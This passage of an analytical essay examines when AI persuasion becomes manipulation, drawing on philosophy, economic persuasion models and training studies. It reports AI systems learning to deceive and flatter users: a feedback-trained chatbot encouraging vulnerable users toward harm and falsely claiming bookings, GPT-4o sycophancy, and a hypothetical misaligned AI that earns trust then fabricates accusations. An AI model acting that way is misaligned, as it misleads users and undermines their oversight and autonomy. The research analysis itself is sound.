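El-Sayed and colleagues saw little harm in tailoring sound reasons to the listener, and thought a persuader may have a responsibility to do so. For instance, someone with a history of burnout should hear the reasons for taking a break from work. By this standard, the argument about dogs is not manipulative. They were warier of cherry-picking, which they considered manipulative when it exploits biases to distract people from what is most relevant, as the one-sided list arguably does.

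Their definitions are less helpful in the other cases. By their definition, fearmongering means exaggerating or inventing dangers, which the story about the old man does not do. But they also class stirring up negative emotions in general as manipulative. The argument about wealth fits neither definition, because its reasons are unsound but it doesn't exploit a bias or misrepresent information. They acknowledge that persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice because people mix them. For example, a fitness coach might cite proven health benefits while also shaming a client about their body.

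The most exact definition covers only deception. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues developed it using causal games, which are diagrams of what each player knows, decides and gains. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates it with a war game. A signaller is strong nine times out of ten and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and a target who sees this decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

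A weak signaller that retreats reveals its weakness, so the target attacks and the signaller gets only 1 point. If the signaller defends, the target holds back and the signaller gets 2. A weak signaller therefore does best by always defending, and the target does best by holding back whenever it sees a defence.

A signaller deceives a target when it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target has a false belief, and the signaller does not share that belief. The definitions of belief and intention refer only to behaviour. For example, a signaller may be strong or weak, and the target decides whether to hold back. The target believes that the signaller is strong if it acts as though it had observed strength and would have acted differently had it observed weakness. The signaller intends the target to hold back if it would have been willing to act honestly had the target been certain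 to hold back anyway. A weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions.

This definition can be applied without settling what goes on inside an AI's mind. Under it, the one-sided list is deception, because Ana acts on a false picture of the farm that the group's AI does not share. The other four messages are not, since none gives her a belief that the speaker rejects. But a whole campaign that changed her values without giving her any such belief wouldn't count as deception either. The definition is also harder to apply to a person than to a game. Sahbane and colleagues checked for deception by running through every possible state of their games, but nobody can rerun Ana's year with a different farm.

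### Looking at where the listener ends up

A test for manipulation can examine the values Ana ends up with instead of the message. *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, a short post about controlling AI, describes an AI tasked with satisfying human preferences. If the AI can change what people want, it has a reason to make them want whatever is easiest to supply. What is easiest depends on how the AI's goal scores different outcomes, so a small change in the scoring could lead it to push people toward quite different values. The post proposes that the process is honest if people's final values do not depend sensitively on the AI's initial values.

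In Ana's case, the test is whether she would have ended up with the same values if the AI that spoke to her had had a different goal. The test is attractive because nobody has to decide which values are right. But if the five messages persuade her, they all fail it. If the animal-protection group's AI had belonged to the growth party, it would have sent her something about wealth. The declared advocate fails too, although it was completely open with her, and so does any honest campaigner who wins people over.

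The test suits Ana's own adviser better, because she doesn't want the adviser's goals to influence hers. But the post acknowledges that the test would still miss an AI that made her agree to whatever it suggested. AIs with many different goals would do this, so her final values would hardly depend on the AI's goal.

Another test is whether Ana would endorse the change after idealised deliberation, meaning thinking and discussion under conditions she would endorse. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) proposes a version for AI. A statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and deceptive if it leads them away from the beliefs they would endorse under those conditions. Neither definition requires the speaker to intend this effect.

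If Ana would still want to give animals more weight after hearing about the farmer's improvements, the one-sided list deceived her about the farm but did not manipulate her choices. If the improvements would have changed her mind, the list also manipulated her choices. The argument about dogs is not manipulation, provided that careful thought would support a sound argument. The argument about wealth is manipulation if careful thought would expose the mistake, even though the party's leaders are sincere. That is a harsh verdict on honest people. But Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to one another, so the verdict may be easier to accept when an AI delivers the argument.

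This test also allows bad methods that lead to good outcomes. If an AI frightened Ana into a choice she would have endorsed after careful thought, the test would allow it, but many people would still object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone manipulates a woman to stop her going back to an abusive partner. This may be right on balance, but it would have been better to find another way.

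### The verdicts compared

In the table, "yes" means that the message counts as manipulation, or as deception in the row for causal games.

| Account | One-sided list | Accurate fear | Sincere but false | Tailored argument | Declared advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, strict version | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes | No | No | Depends on what must be visible | No |
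| Falling short of the speaker's standards | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Falling short of the correct standards | Yes | No | Yes | No | Depends on whether its case is sound |
| Pressure | No | No | No | No | No |
| Indifference to good reasons | Yes | Depends on what else the AI would send | No | Depends on what else the AI would send | No |
| Incentive, intent, covertness and harm together | Only if harmful | No | No | Only if harmful | No |
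| Harm in the process | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
| Deception in causal games | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Dependence on the AI's goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Endorsement after deliberation | Depends on her reflection | Depends on her reflection | Yes | No | Depends on her reflection |

The one-sided list is the only message that most of the accounts class as manipulation, and the only one that leaves Ana with a false belief about the facts.

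The argument about dogs is the example closest to Dai's attack, and the accounts help least with it. Nothing is wrong with the message itself, and judging why the AI sent it takes information that the message doesn't contain. If the adviser blocks it, Ana loses a sound argument. A friend who had chosen the same argument for the same reason would seem merely tactful. One such message may do her no harm, but most of the accounts apply to one message at a time, and a year of sound arguments that all favour one side could leave her with as lopsided a view as the one-sided list did. El-Sayed and colleagues noted that long conversations let an AI persuade people in small steps that they may not notice.

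Being open about one's goal is a partial safeguard. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) ties manipulation to a concealed objective that the user has not consented to and has no reason to suspect, so the declared advocate does not manipulate in this sense. But announcing a goal does not reveal the methods, and an AI could tell Ana whom it works for and then send her something like the one-sided list. The advocate in her case also admitted that it would give only one side, so she at least knows to look elsewhere for the other.

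### Why values are harder than facts

Ana can check the one-sided list against the farm. But judging a change in her values requires a different standard, and people could dispute any standard we might choose for that.

Carroll and colleagues examined several possible standards. The simplest is to judge by the values Ana started with, so any large change in them counts as a harm. But people's values also change without manipulation, often for the better.

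Another standard compares how Ana changed with how she would have changed without the AI. But "without the AI" could mean that she received no messages, messages in the order people wrote them, or messages that a competitor's AI selected, and each could have left her with different values. The change that would have happened anyway also isn't necessarily good. If Ana would have drifted into more extreme politics by herself, then by this standard an AI that kept her moderate pushed her off course.

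One could also ask Ana. Carroll and colleagues suggested asking people in advance what they would want, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. This is promising for questions like how much time to spend on social media next month, but less helpful for moral convictions, because Ana's answer before reading the argument about wealth and her answer after accepting it would each come from one of the sets of values in dispute.

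Idealised deliberation avoids choosing between the old Ana and the new one by making the judge the person she would be after thinking well. But the groups would disagree about what thinking well involves. The religious movement might include prayer and the advice of elders, the growth party a careful count of costs and benefits, and the animal-protection group an afternoon in the shed. Ana could choose the conditions herself, but her choice would reflect her values, so an attacker who can change her values can change that choice too. People who reason in different ways about the farm should eventually agree, because the facts about the farm don't depend on what they think. Metaethicists dispute whether something similar is true of moral questions, and that dispute also made it hard for Dai to define corruption.

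Values also affect judgements that look purely factual. Ana can learn from the figures how many old people die alone, but how much fear is in proportion also depends on how bad it is to die alone. Leaving out the farmer's improvements matters a lot if she objects to crowded sheds, but little if she thinks it wrong to keep hens at all. So people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether the frightening story or the one-sided list was manipulation.

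### Whether the line is clear enough in practice

The distinction between persuasion and manipulation can be useful even if its edges are blurred. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, described persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them instead. Simon considered the two quite different, although people often conflate them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly contrasts reasons that a person can consciously evaluate with influence that often works covertly.

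By Simon's standard, only the one-sided list is probably manipulation, since Ana can inspect and reject the reasons in the other four messages. An adviser could use this standard to warn her about lies, false identities and misleading omissions, even while philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review to which more than 100 experts contributed, also contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion. But it calls the distinction contentious in practice, because researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. Developers could train models to be truthful or to promote users' autonomy, but they would first have to define truth and autonomy. They would also have to choose between what users want in the moment and what they say they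 want after reflection. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, includes manipulation among the harmful behaviours for which AI agents need explicit criteria. According to the report, organisations cannot meaningfully measure whether an agent complies without such criteria.

Some philosophers doubt that an exact definition of manipulation is possible. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that cases of manipulation share no fixed set of features, though they resemble one another in ways such as exploiting weaknesses or lacking transparency. He also argued that no sharp boundary separates manipulation from other influence. Others think practical work can go on without an exact definition. Anne Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence people object to, and whether it really is a problem. Cass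 Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough for a law against the worst forms of manipulation.

Simon's standard and the disagreement among researchers are compatible if the line is clear for crude cases and unclear for subtle ones. A clear rule about deception is enough to deal with a scam, but not with the attacker Dai described, which learns from its failures. If Ana's adviser blocks lies and misleading omissions, the attacker will learn to send sound arguments selected for their effect on her, and stories that are arguably no more frightening than the facts warrant. Most of its messages will eventually be disputed cases, because those are the ones the adviser lets through.

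This problem is narrower than the missing answer key in Dai's fourth premise. People learn to recognise rudeness from examples without defining it, and an AI might learn to recognise manipulation the same way, but somebody has to label the examples. Most people would probably agree on how to label the one-sided list. The right label for the argument about dogs may depend on what else the AI would have been willing to send, which a person who sees only the message can't know.

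## How true and useful statements can mislead

Economists who study persuasion have found several ways to mislead someone who hears only true statements and reasons about them correctly. These methods need only one speaker and one listener. Ana may therefore still need the right label for each message.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether a speaker can gain by persuading someone who is perfectly rational and knows exactly what the speaker is trying to do. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge thinks convicting an innocent defendant is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty.

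The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena, what forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witnesses, but must by law report the full result. Without any investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, because the probability of guilt is 0.3 and she convicts only if it is at least 0.5. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 per cent of defendants.

The prosecutor can do better with a less informative investigation. It always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty. When the defendant is innocent, it points to innocence four times in seven and to guilt three times in seven. For 100 defendants, the results are:

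| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilty (30)** | 30 | 0 |
| **Innocent (70)** | 30 | 40 |

The judge knows all this. When the result points to innocence, she is certain that the defendant is innocent and acquits. When it points to guilt, she works out that 30 of the 60 defendants with this result are guilty, so the probability of guilt is exactly 0.5 and she convicts. She convicts 60 of every 100 defendants, even though she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent.

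The judge is right about 70 of the 100 people, because she convicts 30 who are guilty and acquits 40 who are innocent. If she had heard no evidence and acquitted everyone, she would also have been right about 70. With the investigation, she still makes 30 mistakes, but she convicts 30 innocent people instead of freeing 30 guilty ones. Only the prosecutor gained from the evidence, although every report was true and the judge reasoned correctly.

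The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions because honest evidence cannot change a rational person's beliefs on average. The judge's probability of guilt falls to 0 in 40 cases and rises to 0.5 in 60, and the average is still 0.3. In general:

highest chance of success = starting probability / probability the listener requires

If the judge required a 0.9 probability of guilt, the prosecutor could convict at most one defendant in three. The prosecutor does best by making the judge just sure enough to convict, since making her any surer would use up evidence that could have helped convict someone else.

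The animal-protection group could do the same to Ana. Suppose she will sign a petition against any farm that is at least 50 per cent likely to be cruel, and that 30 per cent of farms are cruel. The group could choose an inspection method that catches every cruel farm but also flags three in seven of the others. It could publish every result and still get her signature against 60 per cent of farms. Her adviser would find nothing false in the reports.

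However, these inspections would not raise Ana's average estimate of how likely a farm is to be cruel. The group gains only because signing is a yes-or-no choice. If she donated a pound for every percentage point of probability, her donations would average the same with or without the inspections. The model is therefore better at explaining how honest evidence can win votes and signatures than how it can change convictions, which vary in strength.

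The model also assumes that the speaker cannot hide or distort a result. Kamenica and Gentzkow thought this reasonable for drug trials, which companies have to register in advance, and for the outside studies that tobacco companies commission on smoking. They proved that a speaker without this constraint can never do better against the same listener, so 60 per cent is a ceiling. According to *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, a patient speaker with no legal duty to report can still come close to that ceiling by building a reputation, and an AI that talks to Ana for years could be very patient.

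Language models can learn this kind of strategy. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had one model try to shift another's position on claims taken from debate websites and similar sources. Stronger models achieved larger shifts and adapted what they revealed as the conversation went on. Cheng and You then trained a small model by rewarding it whenever the listener moved in the desired direction. It became about as persuasive as much larger models, even with listeners it had not trained on. All the listeners were AIs, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond. The 45 people in the study only judged whether an AI listener had changed its beliefs reasonably.

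### What silence reveals

Selective disclosure means saying only true things, but choosing them to sway the listener the way the speaker wants. Most speakers have no duty to report everything. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has the lower lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the buyer doesn't know what other charts the salesman could have brought.

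A sceptical listener can sometimes defeat selective disclosure completely. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed this in 1981, and economists call the result unravelling. Suppose every farm has a certificate with a welfare score from 1 to 5, and all five scores are equally common. Each farmer can show Ana the certificate or say nothing, and wants her to think as well of the farm as possible.

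If Ana assumed that a silent farmer had an average farm, with a score of 3, then farmers with a 4 or a 5 would show their certificates. The silent farms would then be those with scores of 1 to 3, which average 2, so farmers with a 3 would show theirs too. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so farmers with a 2 would also show theirs. Only farmers with a 1 then have any reason to stay silent. Ana can therefore assume a score of 1 whenever a farmer says nothing, and she learns every score. Vague answers don't help the farmers either, because if one truthfully says that a farm scored "at least 3", Ana can assume that it scored exactly 3.

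The argument works only if Ana can check the evidence, because otherwise a farmer could forge a better score. She also has to know what the speaker wants, since she can't assume the worst without knowing whether the speaker would rather hide high or low scores. And she has to know what evidence the speaker could have shown her.

To see why this last requirement matters, suppose that half the farms have never been inspected, and Ana can't tell which. Farmers who scored 1 or 2 can now stay silent and be mistaken for uninspected ones. Her best estimate for a silent farm is about 2.6, so a farmer with a 2 does better by staying silent, while a farmer with a 3 still shows the certificate. Ana therefore estimates that even the worst farm in the county is nearly average, although nobody has told her anything false.

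Moral arguments do not meet these requirements well. Ana can check whether the growth party's conclusion follows from its premises, but no inspector can verify the premise that only wealth matters. She knows what a declared advocate wants, but she may not know when a friend is repeating an argument that some group's AI wrote.

Knowing what the speaker could have said is harder still. Farm scores run from 1 to 5, but nobody has a list of all the arguments about whether a hen's pain matters as much as a child's. If the animal-protection group doesn't mention a good objection, it may be hiding one, it may never have thought of one, or there may not be one. If Ana assumed the worst, that a decisive objection always exists, she could never learn anything from a moral argument. The economist Tadepalli met a similar obstacle in *Bayesian persuasion* when applying the prosecutor model to persuasive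 AI. The model needs a list of the possible states of the world, and Tadepalli expected that in most cases nobody could write one.

How much harm a speaker can do therefore depends on how well the listener understands the speaker's choices. *Strategies of Persuasion, Manipulation and Propaganda* (Franke and van Rooij, 2015) gives an example that can be read as a choice between two investments. The safe one always pays 2. The risky one pays −1, 1, 3, 7, −1 or 1, depending on which of six equally likely situations is the real one. Its average is about 1.7, so a sensible investor chooses the safe one. Then someone selling the risky investment truthfully tells the investor that the last two situations can be ruled out. The average of the remaining four is 2.5, so the investor switches. If the first situation is the real one, the investor loses 1 instead of gaining 2.

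An ideally rational investor would ask why the seller had mentioned only those two situations, and would not be misled. Franke and van Rooij concluded that successful manipulation has to exploit weaknesses such as limited awareness or shallow reasoning about other people's motives. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge has no such weakness and still convicts 60 per cent of defendants. The two results are compatible because the judge is right as often as she would have been without the prosecutor, and loses only the benefit that better evidence would have given her. A speaker can leave listeners worse off on average than if they had heard nothing only if they misunderstand something.

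### Reasoning about filtered evidence

The usual remedy for selective disclosure is to consider both a fact and why one is being told it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagined a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer cannot lie but can leave things out, and points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. The buyer should treat the arguer's choice to mention the stamp as the evidence, and that choice may be much weaker evidence of a diamond than the stamp itself. Evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a claim is commonly called *filtered evidence*, and it can still be useful to a careful listener.

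The size of the correction can be surprising. Suppose Ana thinks a farm is as likely to be cruel as not. Inspectors can check various things about it, each with a 60 per cent chance of being bad if the farm is cruel and 40 per cent if it is decent. The animal-protection group truthfully tells her about three bad things. If she takes them at face value, each multiplies the odds of cruelty by 1.5, so she ends up 77 per cent sure the farm is cruel.

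But suppose the group checked ten things and always reports everything bad it finds. Then the other seven were good, and the probability that the farm is cruel is only 16 per cent. If it checked six things, the good and bad findings cancel out and Ana should stay at 50 per cent. The same three true statements can be evidence for cruelty or against it, depending on how many things the group checked, which Ana may not know.

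A listener may also be unsure what the speaker is trying to do. An essay in Phenomenal World describes someone who flips a coin and says, with a slight grin, that you might want to think about heads. This could be a hint that the coin landed heads, a trick to make you wrongly believe it did, or a double bluff by someone who expects you to suspect a trick. Even a rational listener may not know whether the remark makes heads more or less likely.

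It would be natural to blame these difficulties on how complicated people are. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, argued in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that they remain even if the speaker is honest and simple enough to predict. The argument concerns a listener who follows the rules of probability and has four reasonable qualities:

- The listener gives some probability to every pattern of statements that a computer program could produce.
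- The listener thinks the speaker is honest, and so considers a statement at least as likely to be true as the speaker is to make it at some point.
- The listener's probabilities for a statement and for its opposite never add up to more than 1.
- A computer could calculate the listener's probabilities.

Demski showed that no listener can have all four. Imagine a speaker that follows a simple program to state the theorems of ordinary arithmetic one by one. After enough of them, the listener becomes more than 50 per cent confident that the speaker will continue for ever. If it does, it will eventually state every theorem, so the listener must now give every theorem a probability above 50 per cent, including those the speaker hasn't reached, and the opposite of each theorem a probability below 50 per cent.

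A program that could calculate these probabilities could therefore separate every theorem of arithmetic from every statement that arithmetic disproves. Logicians have proved that no program can do this, so the listener must lack at least one of the four qualities. The difficulty is that understanding why a speaker said one thing may require knowing everything the speaker will ever say.

This result is about the worst case, and people can still sensibly discount what a furnace salesman says. But it means Ana's adviser can't have a complete method for correcting filtered evidence, however powerful its computer. It has to use shortcuts, and an attacker can look for messages that make those shortcuts give the wrong answer.

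### When the speaker also explains the facts

So far Ana has understood the facts she was given. But she often needs someone to explain them, and that person may be the one who chose them. *Strategic Interpretations* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen, 2019) studies a listener who, like a tourist who doesn't speak the local language, can understand only the parts of a message that the speaker explains. The explanations are accurate statistics about what each part has meant in the past.

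In their simplest case, applied to farms, 100 of 300 farms are cruel. Ana will again sign a petition against a farm if it is at least 50% likely to be cruel. A vet and an auditor have each written a technical report on every farm, and each report ends with a code, J or K, that means nothing to her. Cruel farms get a J from both. Every other farm gets one J and one K, and the J comes from the vet for half of these farms.

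For each farm, the animal-protection group sends Ana both reports but explains only one of the codes, always a J. If it explains the vet's code, it shows her the vet's complete record, in which all 100 cruel farms got a J and so did 100 of the others. She correctly works out that half the farms with a J from the vet are cruel, so she signs. The numbers are the same for the auditor, so she also signs when the group explains the auditor's code, and she ends up signing against all 300 farms.

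With a single honest investigation, as in the prosecutor example, the group could have got at most 200 signatures. Ana also does worse than the judge. If she had ignored the group and never signed, she would have been right about 200 farms, but she is right about only 100. Each time, she thinks the chance of cruelty is one half, although across all the farms it is one third. She could have avoided every mistake by learning what both codes meant, since any farm with a K is not cruel.

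Eliaz and colleagues found that the speaker needs no legal duty to report here, because Ana signs every time and the group never has a reason to depart from its plan. The listener's starting probability has to be at least one third for a message with two parts, but this minimum falls quickly towards zero as the number of parts grows. In another of their examples, a general manager gives an employee a feeble handshake and tells him that he "has a future in the company". The head of personnel could explain either the handshake or the phrase, and chooses to explain what the phrase has meant in the past.

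The model assumes that listeners can't find another interpreter and don't infer anything from what the speaker chooses to explain. These assumptions are too pessimistic for a suspicious person with time to spare, but more realistic when a busy person asks an AI to summarise a long document, because the AI then decides both what to mention and how to interpret it. Moral messages also depend heavily on interpretation. A report can tell Ana how much space each hen has, but someone still has to explain why this matters and how to weigh it against the price of eggs. Ana could use the vet's record to check an explanation of a code, but she has no such record for checking a moral explanation.

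### Trust earned by being useful

Ana has less reason to look for another interpreter if the one she has is usually right. Suppose the growth party offers teachers a free AI assistant. It plans lessons, finds mistakes in Ana's tax return and warns her about a pension scheme that later collapses. After two years she asks it which candidate's education policy is better. The assistant gives her a clear and accurate summary that emphasises everything the party cares about.

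Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone deciding whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser can become credible only by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Even an adviser with bad motives therefore has a reason to be helpful, until exploiting the reputation brings more benefit than keeping it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarised this line of research as showing that speakers typically build trust first and exploit it later, which destroys the trust.

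*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives an example in which a board fills a post in each of five rounds. A dull but safe candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. A more capable candidate is worth 1 when pursuing the policy the board wants and 0 when pursuing a different one. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that the capable candidate shares its aims, so it would choose the safe one if there were only one round.

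Over five rounds, the board does better to choose the capable candidate at first. A disloyal candidate, who secretly disagrees with the board, behaves perfectly for three rounds because good behaviour keeps the job, then defects half the time in the fourth round and always in the fifth. The board still gets about 3.9 on average from a disloyal candidate, compared with 2.5 from five rounds of the safe one. So it can be sensible to trust a useful adviser even if the adviser turns out to be disloyal.

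That result depends on every round mattering equally. If Ana asks in the last round whom to vote for, or whether to give the assistant control of her other messages, three good lesson plans may not make up for a bad answer. She could rely on somebody else for the important decisions, but she would have to recognise in time which decisions were important.

A long record of accuracy is also weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems. Suppose Ana starts out 90 per cent sure that her assistant is loyal, and it then gives her 99 accurate answers. If a disloyal assistant would have misled her one time in ten, the odds that hers is loyal are now about 300,000 to 1. But if a disloyal assistant would have answered the first 99 questions accurately and misled her only on the hundredth, she should still be only 90 per cent sure. The 99 answers do show that the assistant is competent, so she will listen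 to the hundredth.

In Sobel's model, an adviser who profits by deceiving people loses its reputation. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to advisers who sometimes make honest mistakes. Investors then can't be sure whether a wrong forecast was a lie, so a dishonest adviser can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Investors can at least see from share prices that a forecast was wrong. But if the assistant nudges Ana towards judging policies by wealth alone, she may never see anything she would recognise as a mistake, and the assistant may keep its reputation.

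A 2026 forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, applies similar reasoning to governments. It argues that a persuasive AI is more likely to be an adviser people have every reason to trust than the salesman they wrongly picture. In its main example, a politician ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state then has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. After that, the politician listens to the AI. Later the AI wants to convince the politician that a longtime human adviser is disloyal, and it makes the accusation in the same helpful tone as all its good advice. Other sources seem to confirm the accusation, but they trace back to the same AI. When the politician asks for the case against the accusation, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments.

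The AI in this story fabricates evidence as well as selecting true statements. The post suggests that highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest would often be enough, but notes that it doesn't argue for this in detail. It also assumes that the AI is already trying to deceive people, either because its training went wrong or because someone tampered with it. Its examples of officials who rely on AI, such as a Pentagon plan to put leading models on all its networks, show that AIs have the opportunity to steer officials but don't show that any has done so.

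The post's most persuasive point is that an official who checks everything a capable AI says will work more slowly than one who trusts it, and may lose out to rivals who trust it. The author doubts that the truth would come out by itself. People have often kept false beliefs while others tried to correct them, and here the AI would also help decide which corrections they saw. A competing AI might expose the deception, if it had reason to and was able to. An AI trying to influence a government needs only claims that a busy person would accept from a trusted colleague. The post doesn't predict that AIs could make people believe anything at all, such as that 1 + 1 = 3.

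Sobel's model also suggests that a disloyal adviser is most dangerous when a single decision is worth more to it than all its future influence, or would make its position permanent. As long as it expects to gain more from keeping its position than from betraying the listener, it has a reason to stay honest. Sobel used this to explain why long partnerships can work without binding contracts. If Ana lets the assistant choose which messages she sees from now on, it no longer needs her good opinion in the same way, because it can filter out messages that might change her mind.

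## Whether attack is easier than defence

A second AI that worked only for Ana could protect her from an assistant like this if it could tell whether the assistant was informing her or steering her. Dai's third and fourth premises imply that such a defender is harder to build than an attacker because of how AI systems learn.

### Two training signals

Dai's third premise depends on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Developers repeat the cycle of trying, scoring and adjusting thousands of times, so they need roughly accurate scores that take little time and few resources to produce.

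Suppose the growth party trains its AI by asking people, before and after each conversation, how far they agree, from 0 to 100, that a policy is good only if it makes the country richer. The AI's score is the rise in their agreement, so it scores 8 when someone moves from 30 to 38. Nobody has to decide whether that person moved for a good reason. Some answers will be careless, but these cancel out over 100,000 conversations.

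Ana's adviser could learn from the same 100,000 conversations, including the answers people gave before and after each one. But someone would also have to label each change of mind as legitimate or not, and mistakes in these labels don't cancel out. If a false moral argument convinces the people doing the labelling, they will mark it as legitimate every time, and more data will train the adviser to repeat their mistake more reliably.

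In experiments on public policy, finance and health, Akbulut and colleagues measured a model's efficacy (how far it changes what people believe and do) separately from its propensity (how much it uses manipulative methods). An attacker needs to measure only efficacy, while a defender needs something closer to propensity, which requires somebody to decide first which methods count as manipulative.

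### Models trained to please users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns when it is scored only on the user's reaction. They started with a small, safety-trained chat model from Meta. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation good or bad, and the researchers retrained the chat model on these ratings over several rounds.

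They tested four situations. In one, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and rated it highly if it supported them, so it learned to encourage them. In another, a tool for booking tickets always failed, but users couldn't see this, and the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, because users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and then gave better ratings. In the fourth, users asked about politics, and it learned to agree with them, however extreme their views.

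The researchers then changed the therapy experiment so that only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It did this even when the users weren't described as gullible. Treating them differently earned the highest score, so the chatbot learned to do it without being told to look for vulnerable people.

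Two countermeasures had limited success. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the chatbot's results on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having a second AI remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking experiment the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. An adviser that blocked only the most obviously manipulative messages to Ana could similarly lead an attacker to use subtler ones.

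These experiments show that an AI system can learn to manipulate users when manipulation is rewarded in training, but not how often manipulating real people would be rewarded. The users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations where they expected problems. They acknowledged that one of these, the advice about harmful actions, was unrealistic.

Companies have since trained models on the reactions of real users. Meta's chatbot lets people attach a heart to an answer, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a model to predict which answers would get one. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts. When the researchers added the predictions to the training score, one version received 28 per cent more hearts in a live test.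 It also became more bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. If hearts were given too much weight, the chatbot could learn to end conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, feed their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had thought the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its test results were good and users in a small trial liked it.

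Users' approval is therefore a poor label for a defender to use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found the same problem on Claude.ai, where users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked disempowering them. Even a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave higher scores to the more disempowering ones. The study acknowledges that people may really want to hand over some decisions, which makes the right label even harder to choose.

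Meta and OpenAI were trying to please users, not change their views. But the same method would work with a different score, and the growth party could use Ana's answer to a question about wealth instead of the heart.

### How slowly values change

A heart reaction arrives within minutes, but a lasting change of values may take years. Someone whose score moves from 30 to 38 during a conversation may be back at 30 a week later. The party wants to know whether Ana will still accept its values at the next election, and whether she will have persuaded her friends. Checking is much less simple when the party has to wait three years to do it.

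Measuring lasting changes in values also takes many people and a long time. Suppose the party wants to compare two ways of talking to people, and one shifts lasting values by a tenth of a standard deviation more than the other, a small but useful difference. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, the party would need about 1,600 people in each group. If it waited a year for each result before starting the next test, it could run only ten tests in a decade, while reinforcement learning normally takes thousands of steps.

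The evidence from training supports this objection. Han and colleagues found that long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to model than heart reactions. When Williams and colleagues rewarded their chatbot over as many as ten steps of conversation, training became unstable and produced no more harmful behaviour than it had with one or two steps. They expected better methods to remove this limit.

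*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained AI characters to keep people chatting on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta could test each new version on real users for seven days, and seven of the eight versions it released increased engagement. Training needed a faster score, so Meta used a model that predicted which answers people would find more engaging. On this model's scores, version 12 won 70.7 per cent of comparisons on user conversations, but the depth of real users' engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. Meta now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

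An attacker who used quick substitutes for lasting change would face the same danger. The attacker's AI might become very good at getting people to say they agree, without changing what they care about. Dai's third premise is therefore right about what people say at the end of a conversation, but too strong as a claim about their lasting values.

Quick reactions can still give an attacker some information about later behaviour. Han and colleagues found that the odds of a new user being active in the second week were 8 per cent higher when the share of that user's first-day messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher. Companies also have commercial reasons to get better at measuring slow effects. After the flattery episode, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give long-term satisfaction more weight, and an attacker could adapt any methods that came from such work.

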